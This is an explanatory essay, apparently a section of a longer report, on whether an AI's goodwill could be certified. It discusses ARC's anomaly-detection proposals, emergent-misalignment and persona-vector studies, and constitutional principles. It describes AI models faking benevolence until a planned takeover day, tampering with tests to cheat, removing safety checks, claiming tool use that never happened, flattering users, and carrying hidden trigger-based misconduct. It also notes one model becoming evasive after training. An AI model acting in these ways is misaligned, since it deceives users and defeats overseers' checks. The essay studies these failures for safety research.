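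Xu illustrates the method with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. The first three build a wall that stops a thief, and the last two each switch on one of two sensors. Pulling the last two is the cheapest way to switch on both sensors, at $2. If the AI does this, the algorithm looks for an explanation that accounts for each sensor separately but not for both being on together. It finds one, because the explanation can omit the coincidence of two faults, so it raises an alarm. If the AI builds the wall instead, any explanation of the separate sensors must include the diamond still being there, which also explains why both are on. The algorithm therefore accepts the wall, even if the AI has never built one. ARC put this idea aside until it knows more about how explanations work.

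Applied to people, the method might show whether a patient's steady pulse and cheerful voice came from good health or from a tampered monitor and a recording. It might also detect the flattering investment adviser, because the user's satisfaction would come from the praise rather than from being better off. Such a certificate would be very valuable, but it would not certify goodwill, because it deliberately allows people to be well for any reason, including that an AI needs them to maintain its power stations. Goodwill allows the AI's means to vary but requires its reason for acting to stay the same.

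### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi's first objection is that honest responses to new situations also have new causes. Suppose the trusted examples contain no nanobots. A thief sends a swarm of them to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm, which shoots down the thief's just before they leave the vault. He doubts that anyone could draw a boundary that classes tampering with the cameras as anomalous and this defence as normal. Others at ARC agree that false alarms would happen, but expect them only in quite outlandish situations. Matolcsi suspects that an unfamiliar model of drill would be enough to cause one. He adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful yet, since nobody has an algorithm to test.

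Xu responds that people could inspect each alarm and add harmless mechanisms to an approved list. With a million trusted examples, and new cases from the same source, he expects about one false alarm in a million cases. This is manageable in a world that changes slowly. But when an unprecedented act of kindness triggers an alarm, inspectors have to judge whether it was kind, a judgement the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

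ARC has also proposed to recognise tampering by its fragility. If an AI honestly defends a diamond and somebody deletes half of its actions, a thief may succeed, but the cameras will still agree with one another. If the AI was tampering with the cameras, deleting half of its actions may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty vault. Matolcsi thinks this is clever but gives a case where it fails. If the thief is tampering with the cameras and the AI is protecting them, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves half the cameras unprotected. The cameras then disagree, and the test wrongly identifies the honest AI as the one tampering. It is also hard to see how this test would apply to goodwill, because half of a kind plan can easily look incoherent. For example, if somebody plans to cancel a friend's holiday and book a better one, deleting the second step leaves only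 the cancellation.

His second objection matters most for goodwill. A model that only pretends to be benevolent is kind in training because kindness helps it gain power, and when it turns on people, it does so for the same reason. A detector that looks for changes of reason may therefore find none.

Filan asked Xu about a model that plans to behave well every day until day 50 and then take over. Xu answered that an explanation of its good behaviour in training would have to include a check of the date that always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the detector should raise an alarm even if nobody knows what the model will do next. Christiano made the same point in 2022, when Vikrant Varma objected that deceptive reasoning might already be part of what explains the training behaviour. If the model repeatedly decides whether to tell the truth and always chooses to, one can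 replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still explain everything it did in training, but this simplified explanation fails when the model first lies.

This is a good answer when the model contains a separate decision that always came out the same way. But a model might instead search for whatever action best serves its aims, and the same search might produce both its many varied, kind replies and its eventual betrayal. An explanation can't replace the search with a constant, because the replies differ. It could only replace a narrower step inside the search that never varied in training, and nobody has shown that such a step must exist.

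Matolcsi's third objection is that the trusted examples may already contain the pretence, because a model might have carried out small, unnoticed acts of subversion in training. Suppose it slanted 1 in 200 of its trusted answers to serve its own ends, while the developer believed that bad reasons accounted for at most 0.1% of them. An explanation that has to cover 99.9% of the answers can't leave out a mechanism behind 0.5%, so the algorithm would treat later slanted answers as normal. The developer could raise ε to 1%, but then every harmless mechanism behind less than 1% of the answers would set off an alarm too.

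### Facts that need no explanation

Researchers at ARC had a long dispute about which facts an explanation may accept without explaining them. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The full reasons for this involve American politics and are not inside the network, so Matolcsi says an explanation of the network has to accept it as a fact about the training text. He then asks why the explanation could not also accept that the model behaves nicely when asked. Such an explanation would fit a benevolent model and one that is only pretending to be benevolent equally well.

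For a time ARC had no clear answer. An earlier ARC overview suggested that even the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess might count as an unexplained regularity, although it follows from the rules. In 2025 ARC hoped to avoid drawing a line by scoring explanations to focus a search on the causes that mattered. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design such a score. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing gravity as the cause of both. A search that rewarded deeper explanations might use its whole compute budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the deception.

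In 2026, Christiano gave the much bolder answer that everything that follows from computation alone needs an explanation. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, an estimator should be able to derive that figure more accurately than a series of games could measure it. An explanation may take as given only facts about data from an unknown source, such as the text people write, and preferably simple ones.

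By this standard, an explanation can assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", which a tiny part of the network's weights can represent, but not that "the model M always behaves nicely when we ask it to". Stating the second as a fact about the data would require describing M, so it would be about as complicated as M itself. Somebody could in principle have produced the data by discarding every case in which M misbehaved, but Christiano says no sensible learning method would adopt so complicated a hypothesis. The explanation should instead assume many simple facts about the data and derive M's behaviour from them.

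This seems to settle the question of principle. ARC might take it as given that people who ask for help in the training text usually receive it, but its explanation would still have to show how the weights turn a request into a helpful reply, whether by imitating the text, working out what the user needs or predicting a rating. As Christiano acknowledges, this answer makes the task much larger, because ARC now has to explain all the structure a network has learned. ARC has also not tested whether it can separate facts about the data from facts about the model.

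An explanation can also stop too soon if it cites somebody's goal without describing how they achieve it. Matolcsi expects food in the shops tomorrow because the staff are competent and it is their job to fill the shelves, and he doesn't need to know how they do it. An explanation of the vault based only on a competent AI wanting the cameras to show a diamond fits honest protection and tampering equally well. "A competent assistant wants its users to look well cared for" has the same fault. The problem also arises whenever an AI delegates work to people or to another AI. Christiano agrees, and says that ARC's methods don't guarantee that an aligned AI will build aligned successors.

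### Christiano's three stages

In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the work into three stages. ARC is now working on precisely defined computational facts, such as how often a program gives a certain output. Next it would extend its explanations to things people can observe and define fairly easily, such as what a camera will show. The last stage concerns hidden structure that nobody can define well. For that stage, he wants to say something like "the presence of a diamond is the property that causes these observable patterns". He has some ideas about why this should work, but calls them "far from a complete story".

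Goodwill belongs to the last stage. One would define it as whatever causes a model's kind words and helpful acts in the trusted examples. The method with two sensors is less useful here than it is for the diamond, because the common cause it finds for the words and acts might be a wish for people's good or a wish for their approval, depending on the model. A certificate could establish at most that a later act had the same common cause as the trusted ones. To conclude that the later act came from goodwill, one would already have to know that the trusted acts did.

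Kumar objected in 2022 that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that knew the diamond was gone while the usual explanation of its predictions still applied, and he thought ARC's definition of knowing ruled this out. Christiano replied that once researchers can find explanations, they can test whether the method detects real cases of tampering, or hidden triggers deliberately trained into a model.

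The existing experiments use cruder detectors and easier cases. EleutherAI, a research group, trained language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". The detector's task, as described in EleutherAI's *mad research update*, is to notice when the model is answering in Bob's way. In *mad research update 2*, detection on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, although the group had trained both models the same way. The detectors did well when a model's internal states for Alice and Bob were far apart, and in Llama they were closer together. The group called the results discouraging. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports further tests on such models, with detectors trained on easy examples that had correct labels. The anomalies in these experiments are faulty rules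 of thumb, and a model that was trying to hide its reasons would presumably be harder to catch.

Winer wrote for ARC in 2026 that mechanistic anomaly detection would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating) if it worked. But he wrote that nobody had turned this hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He could not begin to say how it would work, and ARC had mostly put it aside while it tried to understand why models do well in training. Xu had told Filan three years earlier that the most likely outcome was to "get nothing". *MAD Agenda*, by an outside researcher, proposes some mathematical conjectures and tries to define an anomaly in how a network reaches its output without counting every unusual input as one. Researchers could try to prove or refute a precise conjecture of this kind, but they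 would still need trusted examples of goodwill before they could apply it to a benevolent model.

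## Whether a model holds goodwill as one identifiable trait

A developer who can neither define goodwill nor collect trusted examples of it can still look for it inside the model. A large language model learns from stories, letters and arguments about people who do or don't wish one another well. In doing so, it may have formed one compact representation of goodwill, even if McDowell is right that nobody could write the concept down as rules. If it has, the developer could specify goodwill by pointing to that representation.

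While a network processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list. If a(x) is the list for input x, and v is the direction, then

t(x) = v · a(x)

measures how strongly the pattern is present. A condition such as "t(x) is above 3" is therefore exact enough to certify.

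### What the certificate would claim

A certificate of goodwill based on such a direction would have to make three claims: that the feature is present and really stands for goodwill, that it governs the model's behaviour across the relevant inputs, and that nothing else in the model overrides it. Suppose the developer picks a level τ above which a reading counts as goodwill, and can show that

P(t(x) < τ) ≤ ε and P(bad act and t(x) ≥ τ) ≤ δ.

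Every bad act happens at either a low reading or a high one, so the probability of a bad act is at most ε + δ.

An estimator could in principle bound the probability of a low reading, because the network computes t(x). The other bound requires a test for bad acts, which the developer lacked to begin with. An explanation might establish that bound indirectly by showing that the direction controls which action the model chooses. This approach depends on what the direction represents and how reliably it controls the choice. Most of the evidence concerns malice, because researchers have found that a model can start behaving badly across many subjects at once.

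### Narrow training, broad misconduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and gave it further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code. The users in the examples had not asked for security holes, and the assistant didn't mention them. Afterwards the model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they saw it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same code as material for a security course.

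Training a model on bad code also damaged its conduct outside coding. This suggests that good conduct depends on a single trait, since if it were a set of separate habits, the training should have damaged only the coding habit.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, then showed that code was not essential. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each of its own answers. A score carries far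 less information than a written example, so the researchers suspect that the training draws on something the model already represents.

The misalignment also seemed to be reversible. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training it on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, gives reasons for caution. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples appeared to reverse the model's misalignment, and it then resisted becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Their model and data differed from OpenAI's,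 so this doesn't refute the OpenAI result, but it shows how easily the effect of a superficial feature of the data can be mistaken for a change of character.

Nadaf's experiments on the same Qwen model also failed to reproduce the contrast that made the original finding suggestive. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code with an educational purpose. In the first training step, insecure code did push the model slightly harder toward misaligned answers, as expected. So the purpose behind the code seems to affect this model, but too little to show in its answers.

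### What the directions stand for

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few features at a time, drawn from a set of 2.1 million. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers. They then "steered" the original model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model wrote.

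Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misbehave and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its rise in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the subjects they examined. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice.

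Other groups found directions by simpler means. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo, Turner and co-authors, who subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones:

v = mean of a(x) over misaligned answers − mean of a(x) over aligned answers.

Adding v made an aligned model misaligned. Removing it made many misaligned models more aligned, although each had learned from different data. Researchers at Anthropic automated a similar method in 2025 to produce "persona vectors". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method requires only a description of a trait in ordinary language. In principle, that description could be "wishes people well". The method collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and takes the difference between their averages. Developers can then use the resulting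 vector to monitor the trait or steer the model away from it without retraining.

That vector might stand for a tone of voice. Nadaf tested this by running the same response through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted four directions in each of four unrelated subjects and found that those for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, when chance would give less than 0.001. The shared part overlapped by only 0.18 with a comparable set of directions for writing style, so the representation has a stylistic component but is mostly not a matter of style.

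A representation of goodwill may still describe a character in a text rather than the model's own disposition. A model needs some representation of goodwill to write a convincing novel, including one about someone who fakes it. That representation could be excellent and have no effect on how the model treats its users. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a similar gap for malice. A base model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant, can contain the misalignment direction without coherently behaving badly. Readings can also wrongly suggest malice. A model with perfect goodwill toward a novelist would help write a murderer's speech, and this would presumably activate a feature that responds to villains' words.

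The villains seem to come from human writing. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four openly available models. Steering with single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%, and reversing the steering brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency.

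Reversing a direction for malice doesn't give a direction for goodwill, because a model without malice may simply be indifferent, like the agent that drained a town's reservoir to cool its computers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) came closest to mapping the better end of the range in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models play 275 roles, such as a jester, an oracle and a lawyer, and recorded the average activations for each. The main difference among the roles was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Fantastical figures such as ghosts and bards were at one end, and the models' ordinary assistant character was close to the other, among evaluators, reviewers and consultants.

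This trait is compact and convergent, but it looks more like professionalism than goodwill. The traits at the assistant's end include "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible", and a consultant may have all of them while caring only about the fee. Steering toward that end did make the models more harmless, which is useful, and a developer could honestly certify that a model "stays in its assistant role" on that evidence.

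### Whether the feature governs behaviour

Steering shows that a feature can cause bad behaviour. To show that the feature governs the behaviour, researchers must also show that the behaviour doesn't occur without it. Nadaf made the most direct attempt to show this, by removing the shared persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none in 2,100 attempts, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model, which had never seen the bad data, made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

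These results come from one model. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have blocked more than a broad trait. The results also depend on the training method. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, adjusting a small add-on to the weights moves Qwen2.5 toward the misalignment direction, while adjusting all the weights moves it away.

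It is also doubtful that there is only one trait to find. Wang and colleagues noticed that steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but state no more falsehoods, whereas a sarcasm feature did produce falsehoods. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured this kind of variation systematically. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested the resulting 104 models for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). If r is the rate of a given kind before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, they report

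(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that the training used up. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5.

The eight standard questions gave a fair idea of how much each model had changed overall, but were much worse at showing what had changed. When two models had identical scores on those questions, their scores on the kind of misconduct where they differed most were typically 0.28 apart, compared with about 0.07 from measurement noise alone. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the standard questions, yet their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the misalignment as broad but uneven.

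The developer could respond by certifying several directions, perhaps one each for honesty, fairness and concern. That is reasonable, but it turns the single trait back into a list, and somebody would have to show that the list had no important gaps.

A model can also change little under this kind of training for reasons unrelated to its character. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B shifted by an average of only 0.001. They suspect this was due to its unusual architecture, because their training method adjusted one important component in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral-3-14B changed most, at 0.565, but it also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its apparent misconduct may have been incompetence.

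*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters apart, instead of moving its assistant toward a villain. To test this, the paper proposes training a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep playing other characters as before. If the assistant still turned bad, its character could shift without that damage. If it did not, the persona directions might partly reflect confusion between characters, and a developer could learn less from them about what the model was disposed to do.

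Nearly all these experiments use short questions and single answers. A trait would have to meet a much stronger requirement to govern a long task, in which a model writes code, runs it and uses other tools over hundreds of steps. Even rare lapses would add up, as errors in a world model do.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that good answers in conversation don't carry over to other behavior. They tested a model that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks by tampering with the tests of its code. It gave no misaligned answers on the main set of questions, so it would have qualified for a certificate based on conversation. But it was more likely than an honest version to pretend it had used tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks when they got in the way of its objective.

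Measuring a model's internal features may work better here than asking it questions. GPT-4o also scored 0% on the main questions after fine-tuning on examples of cheating, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained on honest code. In another experiment, the feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, long before the model gave any misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning. A warning is much easier to justify than a certificate because it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

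### Whether anything overrides it

In emergent misalignment, a few ordinary questions are usually enough to reveal the model's bad character. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, created models in which it stays hidden. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes containing poison and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and the misalignment extended well beyond bad recipes.

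Suppose one message in a thousand mentions fishing, and all of those carry the same risk. If testers try 10,000 messages, about ten will mention fishing, and there is roughly a 40% chance that the testers will see nothing wrong in any of the ten. They might never think to check fishing.

Remedies for misalignment can also leave it dependent on cues in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The model then gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mix. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code didn't remove the effect either. The researchers conclude that models can learn "conditional personas", which depend on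 apparently insignificant cues.

An ordinary conversation can also pull a model out of character. Lu and colleagues found that coding and how-to questions kept models close to their assistant role, but emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature made them drift. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers reduced such failures by keeping the model's activations within their normal range along the assistant direction. This supports the idea that the direction influences behavior, but also shows that the model's training had not kept its activations in that range.

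Certifying the internal reading would help with all these cases if the reading dropped whenever the character changed. The bound on P(t(x) < τ) would then cover the fishing questions even if nobody had thought of them, provided the input distribution gave them some weight. Certification would not help if a separate mechanism produced the bad answer while the reading stayed high. To rule that out, an explanation would have to account for every route from the input to the action, which requires far more than locating one feature.

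The certificate would also expire when training resumed. Betley's 6,000 examples are very few compared with a model's original training data. Editing the weights doesn't seem to make a trait permanent. Nadaf tried three ways of removing the misaligned disposition from the weights of finished models, and all failed. In the clearest case, about 97% of the structure that carried it formed again in the directions the edit had cleared. Watching for signs of change in the weights is unreliable too. Rao and colleagues looked for a sharp turn that earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw it the first time they trained a model on risky advice, but not in later rounds, and concluded that such signs don't consistently match behaviour.

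### Training on one general principle

If a model already has a compact idea of goodwill, a developer might be able to invoke it with a short instruction. Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to this by asking whether a model could learn to behave well from the single idea "do what's best for humanity".

1. A language model wrote 97,706 questions designed to bring out worrying traits, such as a wish for power.
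2. Another model wrote two answers to each.
3. A feedback model, with 175 billion parameters, chose between them according to a principle picked at random from a short list. One principle asked which answer would be preferred by "someone who deeply loves humanity".
4. The researchers trained a preference model to predict these choices.
5. They used its scores as the reward for training an assistant.

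For comparison, they trained another preference model with principles aimed at five specific traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, risk-seeking, and insistence on having its own identity.

The general principle worked surprisingly well. A preference model trained with it recognised ordinary harmful answers better than one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. An assistant trained with it expressed much less interest in power or survival than one trained with Anthropic's usual, more detailed principles. People who talked with both assistants found the first about as helpful as the second and nearly as harmless.

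Specific principles still did better at controlling the traits they named. The gap was largest for insistence on an identity, where the general preference model chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is understandable, since it isn't obvious how an AI's claim to an identity affects humanity. The general approach worked adequately only in the largest model.

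The test did not rely only on the general principle of doing "what's best for humanity", because four of the nine questions on the general list asked about threats, risks or harm. Without human examples of helpfulness, the assistant became evasive, telling people to consult an expert and offering to help with something simpler. A model that has learned "what's best for humanity" as "avoid saying anything risky" has not learned to wish people well. Kundu and colleagues say that they measured only what the assistants wrote, and do not assume that the assistants had desires.

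They also see a "potentially huge problem" in leaving the meaning of "good for humanity" to the model, whose interpretation will depend on culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model may favour the perspectives most common in its training data, and that this is hard to detect before people start using the model. Any goodwill direction would have the same problems. Pointing to it avoids writing a definition, but the definition then comes from the model's training data without anyone having read it.

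Later researchers have used both kinds of principle. *C3AI* (2025) selected 15 of 58 principles from Anthropic for training a model, including "Benevolent Intent" and "Humanity First" alongside narrower ones on cultural sensitivity and non-aggression. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compares safety rules for robots against baselines that include "Do what is best for humanity".

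Anthropic now generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, as it explains in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. It grants that rules are more predictable, that violations of them are easier to spot, and that a model is harder to argue out of them. But rules can't cover every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly may do harm where they don't serve their purpose. Anthropic also worries that training on well-meant rules could generalise badly, as narrow training does in emergent misalignment. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this wouldn't benefit the person, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person.

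The constitution doesn't define "good" or "ethical" but uses them in their ordinary sense, so it relies on the model's existing grasp of these words. It also sets a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, which hold even if the model judges that it should break them. And it asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its wider ethical judgement, in case training has failed to give it good values. Anthropic therefore wants some things to override the model's goodwill, and a certificate for such a model would have to state that nothing else overrides it.

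### Whether benevolence is a natural category

A model's own idea of goodwill is easier to trust if different learners tend to arrive at the same one. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that many concepts are natural, meaning that different learners do tend to arrive at them. For example, a box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure, carry nearly all the information about them that matters on the other side of the room. Wentworth expects a wide range of learners, human or artificial, to discover the same summaries, because the way the world works makes them useful.

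His 2020 essay *Alignment by Default* considers whether human values could be such a summary. If they are, a system trained mainly to predict the world would contain a fairly simple model of them. Developers might then need only rough feedback to select that model, just as a child can learn the word "dog" from a few examples because the child already has the category.

Wentworth also describes how this could go wrong. Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to a helpful one in 5% of cases. A model that aims at what is good for people will agree with the raters 95% of the time, while one that predicts their reactions can agree 100%. If both are about equally simple, training will favour the one that predicts reactions. So training could fail to produce goodwill even if goodwill is a natural category, because "whatever the raters like" is a natural category too.

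In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues against convergence. He thinks human kindness came from particular circumstances. Our ancestors lived in small groups, dealt with the same people repeatedly and found it hard to hide their intentions, so being sincerely cooperative often benefited them. They probably also understood other people partly through the same mental machinery they used for their own feelings, which made it natural to share someone else's pain. An AI could learn to predict people in other ways, and could cooperate with them only when it worked out that this would benefit it. Even if training did produce something like compassion, it might differ from ours in details such as whom it covers and whether it survives reflection.

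Soares's argument is about what an AI would want, not whether it would understand niceness, so finding an accurate representation of goodwill inside a model would not answer it.

Christiano replied to a related argument by Soares in 2023. He pointed out that people care at least slightly about what much weaker creatures want, and that an AI shaped by human data might do the same. Devoting even a trillionth of its resources to people's wishes could be enough to leave humanity alive. Soares doubted that such slight concern would be directed at actual people and what they actually want. Christiano's reply has some force as an argument that humanity might survive. It gives much less support for certifying goodwill, because an agent that spares people using a trillionth of its resources would have abandoned them if sparing them had required more.

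The experiments partly support both sides. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main axis of character in models from three different companies, which fits Wentworth's expectation. But all three models learned from human writing, so the agreement might show only that they learned from similar text, and it doesn't show what a system trained without human writing would find. The base model contained a misalignment direction without acting on it, which supports Soares's distinction between understanding a motive and having it. But Nadaf made a well-behaved model act badly just by adding a few directions that it already contained. In present language models, it may therefore take only a small change to go from representing a character to behaving like it, and this might be true of benevolent characters as well as malicious ones.

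Human writing also contains many people who, like the flattering investment adviser, appear kind because they want to please. To distinguish them from well-wishers, researchers could write pairs of stories with the same words and deeds, in which the helper wants the other person's good in one and their approval in the other, and extract the direction that separates them. They would then need to test whether that direction predicts the model's own choices when flattery would please a user but leave them worse off.
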